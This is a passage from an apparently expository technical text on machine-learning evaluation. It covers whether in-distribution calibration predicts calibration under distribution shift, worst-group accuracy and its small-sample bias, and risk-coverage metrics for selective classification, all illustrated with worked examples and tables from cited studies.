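A developer choosing between models needs to know whether the one with the best ID calibration will also have the best OOD calibration. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues published encouraging evidence. They released calibration measurements for 180 image classifiers, and their main comparison covered seven families, from AlexNet (2012) to the then-new vision transformers. They tested the models on ImageNet and on four shifted versions of it: newly collected photographs, artificially corrupted images, artworks and cartoons, and photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. If no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, generally none did on the shifted data either.

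This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can make that list through accuracy alone. Within most families, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ID data but better calibrated under strong corruption. A developer who chose the family with the best ID results would have done well, but then choosing the model in that family with the best ID calibration might have been a mistake.

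Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, drawn from ten tasks with natural shifts. For each metric, they measured how well the models' ID ranking matched their OOD ranking. The match was weakest for calibration error, among metrics that also included accuracy, log loss and resistance to adversarial attacks.

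Lehmann and colleagues made the same comparison under controlled corruption, using Kendall's tau. The 16 encoders form 120 pairs, and tau measures how many of them stay in the same order. A tau of 0.39 means that about 83 pairs keep their order, and a tau of 0.07 means that about 64 do, hardly more than the 60 expected by chance.

| First ranking | Second ranking | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, cloud level 3 | 0.39 |
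| Accuracy, clean | ECE, cloud level 3 | 0.27 |
| ECE, clean | ECE, cloud level 3 | 0.07 |
| ECE, clean | ECE, cloud level 5 | 0.04 |
| ECE, cloud level 3 | ECE, cloud level 5 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, sensor noise level 3 | 0.05 |

The encoders' accuracy ranking on clean images partly holds under cloud, but their ECE ranking does not. The two ECE rankings under cloud agree well with each other, so the differences between encoders there are real and stable, but they have little to do with the differences on clean images. Four of the encoders show how far the order can change.

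| Encoder | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud level 3 | ECE, motion blur level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Clay | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Prithvi | 0.062 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Swin-Tiny has the worst calibration of all 16 encoders on clean images but the best under cloud, while Clay goes from one of the best to one of the worst.

The exact values of tau deserve little weight. If two rankings of 16 models were unrelated, tau would still have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so even the gap between 0.39 and 0.07 could be due to chance. Lehmann and colleagues rely instead on the decline in agreement with severity, which occurred for all three corruptions. Accuracy has no general advantage either, since its ranking of the models did not hold under sensor noise. The corruptions were also artificial, and fine-tuning the encoders might have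 changed the results.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement follows from a simple identity. If the signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy, then

OOD gap = ID gap + accuracy lost − confidence lost

Under a mild shift, a model loses little accuracy or confidence, so most of the OOD gap comes from the ID gap. Under a severe shift, the drops in accuracy and confidence matter more. In the satellite experiment, every encoder had an average ECE of 0.064 or less on clean images. The signed gap can't be larger than the ECE, so the ID gap had little effect on the result at cloud level 3. At that level, average accuracy fell by 0.50, from 0.84 to 0.34, and average ECE rose to about 0.35, which suggests that confidence fell by only about 0.15.

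In the same experiment, under the lightest motion blur, ViT-L/16 still had one of the two lowest ECEs (0.02), and Prithvi and Swin-Tiny still had two of the three highest (0.08 and 0.07). When Lehmann and colleagues tested models that classify every pixel of an image, the tau for ECE under sensor noise fell from about 0.57 at level 1 to about 0.05 at level 3.

A ranking is also more likely to survive a shift if the models differ greatly in accuracy to begin with. AlexNet gets over 40% of ImageNet wrong and the best models in the 2021 comparison only about 10%, so a shift would have to affect them very unequally to reverse their order. The encoders in the satellite experiment were closer, with 15 of the 16 having clean accuracies between 0.775 and 0.881.

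Some of the differences in their clean ECE may also be noise. Three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, compared with the 40,000 ImageNet images Minderer and colleagues had, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.04 on a test set of about 1,000. Calibration rankings were unstable in the satellite experiment even without a shift. Cutting the training data from 75% of the full set to 1% left the accuracy ranking largely intact (a tau of 0.75) but not the ECE ranking (0.28). The ECE ranking also changed more than it did between random seeds, so noise probably explains only part of the instability.

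Accuracy alone can create a correlation between ID and OOD calibration. A more accurate model often loses less accuracy under shift, so its overconfidence grows less. If accurate models are also better calibrated on ID data, then ID calibration will predict OOD calibration even if it adds no information beyond accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration on the shifted datasets. They also removed the part of the Brier score and log loss that a linear fit on error rate could predict, and the differences between model families remained largely the same. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain all the differences in calibration, but a study that doesn't control for it can easily overstate how well calibration transfers.

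Uninformative models can also have a low ECE, so Naganuma and colleagues advise comparing ECE mainly among models with high accuracy. In the satellite experiment, the 16 encoders averaged 15% accuracy under the heaviest cloud, so even the best-calibrated one would be of little use there.

The study by Wenzel and colleagues is the best single guide to natural shifts because it covers so many of them. Its results suggest that evaluators should treat good ID calibration as weak evidence of good OOD calibration, and give it more weight only when they have reason to expect a mild shift.

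### Calibration in several domains at once

Calibration on a single dataset may be weak evidence of how a model will behave on a new one, and checking it on many different datasets could give stronger evidence. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues describe patients to whom a model assigns a 90% chance of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on a feature whose link to the illness varies between hospitals. Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model calibrated in enough domains at once cannot be relying on such spurious correlations.

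A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose half the patients in every hospital are ill, and the model adds up two features to get a score s, which it treats as the log odds of illness. Both features are normally distributed and independent of each other among the ill and among the healthy, with the same variance in both groups. Bayes' rule then gives

true log odds = s × m / v

where m is the difference between the average scores of ill and healthy patients, and v is the variance of the score within each group. The model is calibrated only in hospitals where m equals v.

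One feature is stable, with an average 1 higher in ill patients and a variance of 1 in every hospital. The other is spurious. Its average is higher in ill patients by 1 in hospital D and by 3 in hospital E, but lower by 1 in hospital F. Its variance is 1 in D, 3 in E and 1 in F. The table compares a model that uses only the stable feature with one that gives both features the same weight.

| | Hospital D | Hospital E | Hospital F |
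|---|---|---|---|
| m and v, stable feature only | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| m and v, both features | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 2 |
| Share ill at a score of 73%, stable feature only | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Share ill at a score of 73%, both features | 73% | 73% | 50% |

The model that uses the spurious feature is perfectly calibrated in hospitals D and E, so two hospitals are not enough to detect the problem, but it is miscalibrated in hospital F. Requiring calibration in each hospital adds an equation that the model's weights must satisfy, and with enough hospitals the only solution gives the spurious features no weight.

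The general theorem covers a linear classifier and any number of normally distributed features. If d of the features are spurious, a classifier calibrated in more than 2d domains must give them zero weight, unless the domains' means and variances satisfy a special relationship, which has probability zero if they vary freely. Outside that exception, the classifier is also calibrated in every new domain of the same kind.

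The theorem rests on demanding assumptions, including perfect calibration and unlimited data, and a model with thousands of spurious features would need thousands of domains. It also assumes that illness is equally common in every domain. In the earlier example of label shift, hospital B's lower prevalence was enough to make the model miscalibrated, even though it used no spurious features. Poor calibration across domains is therefore a reason to look for spurious features, but it doesn't prove that the model uses them. Because a constant forecast can be calibrated, Wald and colleagues also require accuracy. They regard the theorem as motivation for their method, not a full justification.

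Their experiments gave some support to the idea. In one, they trained 300 models on images of digits whose colour predicted the label during training but had the opposite relationship to it in the test. Models with lower average ECE across the training domains tended to have higher OOD accuracy (correlation −0.92). In another, they trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Penalising calibration error in each training hospital raised average accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%, but they trained each model only four times, and accuracy without the penalty had a standard deviation of 14 points. Recalibrating the finished model gave about 71%, whether they pooled the hospitals or prioritised the worst-calibrated one. On satellite images, prioritising the worst-calibrated domain did help, with 37.2% accuracy in the worst unseen region compared with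 33.1% for pooled recalibration.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the idea on a much wider range of data and found no consistent link between calibration on several held-out domains and accuracy on another OOD domain. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects, but less accurate on DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches and other art.

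This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover models that merely have lower calibration error. Such a model could still rely on a spurious feature, or could have become less confident without learning anything better. The coloured digits were also an unusually favourable test because a single strong spurious feature determined the result. Calibration across domains is worth checking as a warning sign, but a developer who wants the most accurate OOD model should compare accuracy on held-out OOD data, which Wenzel and colleagues found to be the best predictor.

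### What an evaluator can do

The most useful step is to measure calibration on several shifts, including at least one natural shift similar to the one expected. Wenzel and colleagues found that, for every metric, results on held-out OOD datasets predicted results on a further OOD dataset better than ID results did. Artificially corrupted data were a poor substitute for these held-out datasets on most metrics, but for calibration they were clearly more informative than clean ID data. One type of corruption is not enough, though. Swin-Tiny, for example, was the best-calibrated encoder under moderate cloud but only average under motion blur.

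Evaluators should report the signed gap next to ECE, along with accuracy and average confidence. Overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence, and the two need opposite corrections. The signed gap can also show when temperature scaling is risky. If a model is underconfident on ID data, scaling will raise its confidence, which is likely to worsen calibration on harder data. Almost all the encoders in the satellite experiment became overconfident under corruption, and their confidence also became a poor guide to which answers to withhold.

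If the evaluator expects covariate shift and has unlabelled data from the new site, they can use importance weighting to adapt the calibration. The evaluator weights the old cases to match the mix of inputs at the new site, as in the section on covariate shift, and fits the temperature or another correction to the weighted cases. In the earlier example, a score of 0.8 covered 100 older patients with a 90% risk and 100 younger ones with a 70% risk. If three quarters of the patients with that score at the new site are young, each younger patient gets a weight of 1.5 and each older one a weight of 0.5. The weighted share of ill patients is then (0.5 × 90 + 1.5 × 70) / 200 = 75%, so the score should fall from 0.80 to 0.75.

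Such a correction isn't always necessary. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that calibration survives covariate shift exactly when, for every score, the cases with that score have the same average true probability at both sites. If older and younger patients still made up equal shares of those scoring 0.8, that score would remain correct, however much the rest of the patient mix had changed.

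Importance weighting becomes unreliable when some inputs are much more common at the new site than at the old one. Suppose a kind of patient makes up 1% of 1,000 old cases but 90% of the new ones. The ten such old cases each get a weight of 90, and the other 990 get a weight of about 0.1, so the correction depends almost entirely on ten patients. A standard measure of effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 12. Heavily clouded images are an even worse problem, because almost nothing in a clean dataset resembles them.

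Dong and colleagues avoid these weights by training the model so that, at each level of confidence, the average estimated probability is the same at both sites. But these probabilities come from a classifier trained on the old labels, so they may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. Both methods also assume pure covariate shift, which an evaluator can check only with some labels from the new site.

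## Worst-group accuracy and what it leaves out

Importance weighting requires an estimate of the new mix of inputs. Without one, an evaluator can use worst-group accuracy (WGA) to find how badly the model could do under any mix of known groups. The evaluator computes accuracy separately in each group and reports the lowest value.

### The lowest accuracy over all mixtures

WGA is the lowest overall accuracy that any mixture of the groups can produce, as long as the cases within each group stay the same. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when all the new data come from the worst group.

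The same argument holds for average loss, and Group DRO, a widely used training method, relies on it. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, which prepares the model for the worst mixture without anyone having to guess that mixture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares Group DRO with ordinary training (ERM) on two standard datasets. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men.

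| | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 97.3% | 62.6% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| CelebA, ERM | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 92.6% | 89.3% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, and by that measure ERM is better on both datasets. But if the new data came mostly from the worst group, ERM would get more than a third of the birds wrong and do no better than chance on hair colour.

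### When the guarantee fails

WGA doesn't measure accuracy on groups that are missing from the test set. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) study a version of Waterbirds in which the training data contain only three of the four combinations of bird and background. They prove that a model can still learn to handle the fourth if the bird and the background make separate, additive contributions to the log-probability of an image. This gives developers some reason for optimism about a missing group, but they still need labelled cases from that group to measure the model's accuracy on it. A model with a high WGA can also do badly on subsets that nobody has labelled.

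The guarantee also assumes that each group stays the same. Jo and colleagues tested Group DRO on data in which the smallest group itself had changed.

| Dataset | Change in the smallest group | WGA without the change | WGA with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Test images rotated by 90° | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in the test | 94.1% | 91.7% |
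| CelebA | No glasses in training, glasses in the test | 89.3% | 59.8% |

On CelebA, average accuracy hardly moved (92.6% to 92.4%), because blond men make up only about 1% of the data. A training method that Jo and colleagues designed for such changes did better, but its worst-group accuracy (WGA) still fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. The Waterbirds figure without the change comes from a version of the dataset with corrected labels. In the original dataset, three species of landbird are mislabelled as waterbirds, and WGA without the change was only 90.6%, so the change seemed to improve the model.

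### Computing WGA

The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any results. Researchers usually define each group by combining the label with another attribute, such as the clinic, because a model that relies on a spurious correlation tends to fail on unusual combinations of the two.

| Group | Patients | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main clinic, ill | 80 | 64 | 80% | 70–87% |
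| Main clinic, healthy | 720 | 684 | 95% | 93–96% |
| Outlying clinic, ill | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Outlying clinic, healthy | 180 | 171 | 95% | 91–97% |

Overall accuracy is 92.9% and worst-group accuracy is 50%, but the latter is calculated from only 20 patients. The confidence intervals are Wilson intervals, which remain sensible for small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing subgroups, uses them for accuracy, sensitivity and similar metrics. For AUROC in groups of 50 or fewer, it uses a special method because the usual intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

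Bootstrapping is a common alternative. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for early-warning systems, resamples its test set 5,000 times for each group and metric, including a group of 42 people. Resampling the test set shows the uncertainty from the test set but not from retraining the model. It also fails when a model gets every case in a group right, because every resample is then perfect and the interval has no width. By contrast, if a model gets both cases right in a group of two, the Wilson interval is 34% to 100%.

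The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Two labels, two sexes, four age bands and three scanners give 48 groups, so 1,000 patients would average about 21 per group. In a diabetes data example in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half the groups had fewer than 25 people.

### Why the lowest value is usually too low

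Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and the test set has 50 cases from each. The measured accuracy in a group then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 5.7 percentage points. The four measured accuracies will vary around 80% by chance, and WGA is the lowest of them. The expected minimum of four independent, roughly normal values is 1.03 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected WGA is 80 − 1.03 × 5.7 = 74%. The table gives the expected WGA for other numbers and sizes of groups, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group.

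| Number of groups | 10 cases each | 50 cases each | 200 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% | 75% |
| 100 | 45% | 65% | 73% |

Two benchmarks with different numbers of groups can therefore give the same model very different WGAs. The gap between the best and worst groups has the same problem. With four groups of 50, it would average about 12 points even if there were no real gap. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that exaggerated gaps could lead developers to correct a disparity that is negligible or absent.

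Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) saw WGA fall in practice as they added groups in *Stylized Meta-Album*. They redrew photographs in different artistic styles and trained models on up to 144 groups (12 classes in 12 styles). On two of the smaller datasets, WGA fell to nearly zero while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Noise explains only part of this fall, because adding classes also makes the task harder. They estimate the effect of noise as √(2 ln G) standard deviations for G groups, which is accurate only when G is very large. For four groups of 50, this formula would give a WGA of 71% instead of the correct 74%.

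With 144 groups, no method that lacked group labels clearly beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on any of the eight datasets that Mussard and colleagues tested. They suggest that variety in the training data makes models rely less on spurious correlations. That may be right, but a worst-group accuracy near zero could also hide real differences between methods.

When researchers train a model several times, worst-group accuracy depends on whether they average across runs before or after finding the worst group. Suppose two groups score 70% and 90% in one run and 90% and 70% in the next. Each group averages 80%, so averaging first gives a worst-group accuracy of 80%, while finding the worst group in each run and then averaging gives 70%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which studies AI training on human preferences, finds the worst group in each run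 before averaging. It states that the result differs from the worst of its displayed group averages, which few readers would otherwise guess.

### Remedies for small groups

The simplest remedy is a minimum group size. Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within about ±5 points takes roughly 250 cases. But dropping every smaller group excludes the people WGA is supposed to protect, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* objects that this further marginalises already marginalised groups. An evaluator who can't collect more cases should at least list the groups left out.

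Another option is to borrow information from other groups, as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* does with a regression model. A cruder way is to add 20 imaginary patients with 80% accuracy to every group. For ill patients at the outlying clinic, this changes the estimate from 10/20 = 50% to 26/40 = 65%. Such estimates are less noisy and usually closer to the truth on average. But if the model does fail in one unusual group, these estimates make the failure look milder, so they should appear next to the raw counts.

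Simultaneous intervals keep the raw estimates and show their uncertainty. With four groups, the evaluator can give each a 98.75% interval, so that all four contain the true values at least about 95% of the time. When they do, true WGA lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. In the clinic example, this range is 26% to 74%. When comparing two methods group by group, researchers can use a similar correction for multiple tests, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* does for its six groups. However, its intervals don't account for the uncertainty from having picked those groups after exploring the data.

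Instead of WGA, an evaluator can rank the groups from worst to best and average accuracy over, say, the worst 10% of the test set. In the clinic example, this covers the 20 ill patients at the outlying clinic and the 80 ill patients at the main one, and the model is right on 74 of these 100. This 74% is the lowest possible overall accuracy if no group becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test set. That is often a more realistic worst case than the one WGA describes, a hospital where every patient is ill and comes from the outlying clinic. The estimate also rests on 100 patients instead of 20, although choosing the worst groups from the same data still biases it downwards.

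I would not expect one remedy to suit every purpose.

The raw counts with simultaneous intervals are the safest choice for flagging a possible failure, but the average over the worst fraction of cases is more stable for comparing models across many small groups.

### Why a higher WGA can mean lower precision

When groups combine the label with an attribute, accuracy among a clinic's ill patients is the model's sensitivity there, and accuracy among the healthy ones is its specificity. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is then the lowest recall of any class in any attribute group. It doesn't account for precision, so developers can raise a model's WGA by making it call more patients ill, for example by lowering its alarm threshold and changing nothing else.

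| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Main clinic, ill | 64/80 = 80% | 72/80 = 90% |
| Main clinic, healthy | 684/720 = 95% | 612/720 = 85% |
| Outlying clinic, ill | 10/20 = 50% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Outlying clinic, healthy | 171/180 = 95% | 153/180 = 85% |
| **WGA** | **50%** | **80%** |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.9% | 85.3% |
| Precision of alarms, both clinics | 74/119 = 62% | 88/223 = 39% |
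| Precision of alarms, outlying clinic | 10/19 = 53% | 16/43 = 37% |

Lowering the threshold raises WGA by 30 points without changing the model's scores or its AUROC. It finds 14 more ill patients but adds 90 false alarms, or about six for each extra patient found. That would be a good trade for the surgeons who accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, but a bad one where false alarms have more serious consequences.

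Yang and colleagues found this pattern in a study of more than 10,000 models, trained with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Models with higher WGA tended to have higher group-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the group accuracies, but lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class. Since the study measured worst-case precision by class and not by group, a separate precision for each clinic, as in the table, would be a useful addition.

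Their other results suggest that adjustments much like a change of threshold account for much of the gain in WGA. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which one class is much rarer than the other, giving the rare class more weight in training raised WGA from 41.7% to 73.7%. They also separately rebalanced the final classifier and the part of the network that extracts features from the input. Where class imbalance was the main problem, rebalancing only the classifier raised WGA by 11.9 points, while rebalancing only the feature extractor lowered it by 0.2. Where spurious correlations were the main problem, the changes were +8.1 and −0.3 points. Retraining the classifier can also change which features it relies on, so the gains don't come purely from shifting the threshold. Still, a researcher who reports a higher WGA should show that changing the old model's threshold would not have achieved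 the same result.

The link between worst-group accuracy (WGA) and calibration is less clear. Yang and colleagues report that WGA is negatively correlated with expected calibration error (ECE) and call this a trade-off. But a lower ECE is better, so a negative correlation would mean that models with higher WGA tend to be better calibrated.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers often have no group labels for their validation data, the held-out data they use to choose between models, so they can't measure worst-group accuracy (WGA) on it. Yang and colleagues tested which metric to use instead. For each model, they picked the stopping point in training that scored best on a given validation metric, then compared its test-set WGA with that of the best possible stopping point.

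| Validation metric | Average WGA lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 3.4 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 5.5 |
| AUROC | 6.7 |
| Log loss | 9.8 |
| Overall accuracy | 10.2 |
| Brier score (eight two-class datasets) | 11.5 |
| ECE | 17.9 |

The contrast was even greater on the six datasets in the main comparison, where selecting by overall accuracy lost 15.0 points and selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8. Most of this difference came from datasets with a rare class. On CheXpert, the losses were 30.9 points for overall accuracy and 0.4 for worst-class accuracy, whereas on cat and dog pictures with nearly balanced classes they were 1.9 and 1.5. The proper scores did poorly because they too are averages over all cases, which mostly reflect the largest groups. A developer who selects by them can't assume that the worst group will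 do well.

Worst-class accuracy can be high even when a model fails on a small group within a class. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a model to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. In the training and validation data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. The model classified 198 of 200 validation images correctly, so its worst-class accuracy was at least 98%. On a test set with groups of equal size, its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%, because it had learned to tell the hospitals apart.

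Group labels would not have solved the problem of choosing a model here, since each of the two small groups had only eight training images and two validation images. Suppose one model is right on 80% of such a group and another on 60%. With two validation images, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time.

Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting models that rely on spurious correlations, and they consider model selection with so few cases "inherently unreliable". For example, they used Group DRO on a model that was supposed to recognise smiles but relied on a watermark. WGA on the test set was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic tool, although only 20% of the images that the tool put in one of the small groups belonged there. The test set had 4,850 images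 per group, so noise in the test can't explain the difference.

For most of the methods, models were selected by average group accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy (WGA). The average is less noisy, but it can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls. In one experiment on hair colour, a correction raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered WGA from 38.2% to 35.8%.

As a compromise, Mussard and colleagues propose selecting by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. They tried this with one training method on six datasets. With 64 groups, it gave a higher test WGA than selection by validation WGA on five of the six, and raised the average from 43.3% to 47.3%. Much of that gain came from a single dataset of birds. Selection by overall accuracy gave 43.8%, no worse than selection by WGA. These validation sets were balanced across groups, so overall accuracy gave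 the small groups much more weight than it usually does, and the result therefore doesn't contradict the findings on overall accuracy in the table.

### How much weight WGA deserves

The tissue images are the best example of why WGA is useful. The model had a validation accuracy of 99% but was nearly useless for some patients. WGA can reveal a failure this large even when it is noisy. One of the small groups had only two validation images, and the model got both wrong, which would happen only 4% of the time if its true accuracy there were 80%.

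If two models' errors are independent, a researcher needs about 900 cases from the worst group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement in that group's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Many published comparisons rely on smaller differences in smaller groups.

The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of model. If the evaluator of the two clinics had grouped patients only by diagnosis, the lowest accuracy at the old threshold would have been 74% instead of 50%. Grouping them only by clinic would have given 90.5%, because most patients at both clinics are healthy. Merging groups can raise WGA, so evaluators have good reason to fix the groups in advance and publish the count and accuracy for each.

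Critics of equality measures also worry about levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. This objection is strongest against metrics that measure only the gap, because a model that is right on 50% of every group has no gap. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, choosing models by the smallest gap between classes lowered WGA by 27.2 points on one dataset with 60 classes, compared with 5.3 points when choosing by worst-class accuracy. WGA can't rise if every group does worse. But it doesn't reflect improvements outside the worst group, so a model with accuracies of 80% and 80% scores the same as one with 80% and 99%, and higher than one with 79% and 99%. Few people would accept a loss of 19 points in one group for a gain of one point in another. Reporting average accuracy next to WGA makes such trades visible.

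### Calibration in the worst group

A model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated in every group. In the earlier example, older and younger patients with a score of 0.8 had true risks of 90% and 70%, so the overall calibration error was zero and the error in each group was 0.10. An evaluator can detect this by computing ECE within each group and reporting the highest value.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a related definition, which weights each group's ECE by the group's share of the data before taking the maximum. This weighting can hide poor calibration in small groups. If 2% of patients have an ECE of 0.30 and the other 98% have an ECE of 0.01, the weighted values are 0.006 and 0.0098, so the maximum comes from the large, well-calibrated group. The weighted version suits theoretical work, but someone looking for badly served minorities needs the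 unweighted one.

The unweighted version is biased upward in two ways. ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, and taking the highest of several noisy values raises it further. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated with confidence close to 80%, and each of four groups has 50 cases in five equal bins. The expected ECE in each group is about 0.10, while the expected maximum is about 0.13 and would be higher with more groups.

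Training a model to be calibrated in every group also takes far more data than ordinary calibration. Without groups, the model can simply predict the average risk for everyone, and the number of cases needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number needed by the original algorithm for calibration in every group grows roughly as 1/ε⁷. Halving the error would then take about 128 times as many cases, instead of four times as many.

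For small groups, the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy is a better starting point than ECE because it needs no bins. But with 50 cases and 80% accuracy, its standard error is nearly six percentage points, so only large gaps are detectable. Where the groups are large enough for ECE, the evaluator can simulate the noise floor as before, but record the highest group ECE in each simulation.

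## Using confidence to abstain, to form prediction sets and to estimate accuracy

A clinic can use a model's confidence in three ways. It can let the model answer only when confidence is high and send the other patients to a doctor. It can ask the model for a set of plausible diagnoses instead of a single one. If it has no labels for its new patients, it can try to estimate the model's accuracy from its confidence. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so each needs its own metric.

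### Error rate against answered share

A model that can abstain answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs the model answers. If the confidence is informative, raising the threshold also lowers the error rate among the answers. The risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage for every threshold.

The usual summary is the area under the curve. The evaluator ranks the n cases from most to least confident, finds the error rate R_k among the k most confident cases, and averages over all k:

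area = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

A smaller area is better. Suppose a model gets two of ten cases wrong. If the errors have the lowest confidence, R_k is 0 for k up to 8, then 1/9 and 2/10, so the area is 0.031. If they have the highest confidence, R_1 and R_2 are 1, R_3 is 2/3, and so on down to R_10 = 2/10, so the area is 0.486.

| Confidence of the two errors | Accuracy | Area | Excess area | AUROC for errors |
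|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| Random (on average) | 80% | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.5 |
| Highest | 80% | 0.486 | 0.455 | 0 |

The excess area is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for the best possible ordering, which ranks all errors below all correct answers. The AUROC for errors is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. It differs from the ordinary AUROC, which compares two classes, such as ill and healthy patients.

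When cases have equal confidence, the area can depend on the order in which a file lists them. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that may abstain, avoids this by averaging over all orders of the tied cases.

### Why calibration hardly helps

Abstention metrics measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors, which calibration doesn't guarantee. The model in hospital A has 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, so its top-label ECE is zero. But because its confidence is the same for every case, its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, and using confidence to decide when to abstain would be no better than picking patients at random. Conversely, a badly calibrated model can still give its errors the lowest confidence.

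Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence when there are more than two classes, but not when there are only two. Suppose a model gives one image probabilities of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175, and another 0.60, 0.40 and almost zero. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probabilities to 0.49 and 0.55, so the second image now has the higher confidence.

Such changes usually make little difference. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved ECE but left the excess area largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced it most, because averaging several models can reorder the cases. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against recalibrating with a few wide bins, because every case in a bin then gets the same confidence.

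Calibration matters if a clinic has fixed its confidence threshold in advance. Under a rule such as "answer above 80%", temperature scaling changes which patients the model answers for, even if their ranking by confidence stays the same. The evaluator should report the share of patients answered for and the error rate among them at the clinic's threshold, as well as any area under a curve.

### Flaws in the area measures

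An error at the top of the ranking affects every R_k, so it adds far more to the area than an error further down, and this can make a worse model look better. With ten cases, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area, while one in last place adds only 0.01.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 10 | 5 and 6 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
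| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Area | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.259 |
| Generalised area | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.165 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same accuracy and the same AUROC for errors, but model 1's area is twice as large as model 2's. Model 3 has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than model 1, yet its area is smaller than model 1's.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, identify this flaw and propose the generalised area in the last row. It divides the number of errors among the answers by all cases, not only the answered ones, before averaging over the thresholds. For large test sets it equals

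generalised area = (1 − AUROC for errors) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

where a is the accuracy. Improving either the accuracy or the ordering always lowers it. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching to the new measure changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the old area preferred a method with both lower accuracy and worse ordering, because of a few confident errors by its rival. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so the old area also exaggerates the effect of bad labelling.

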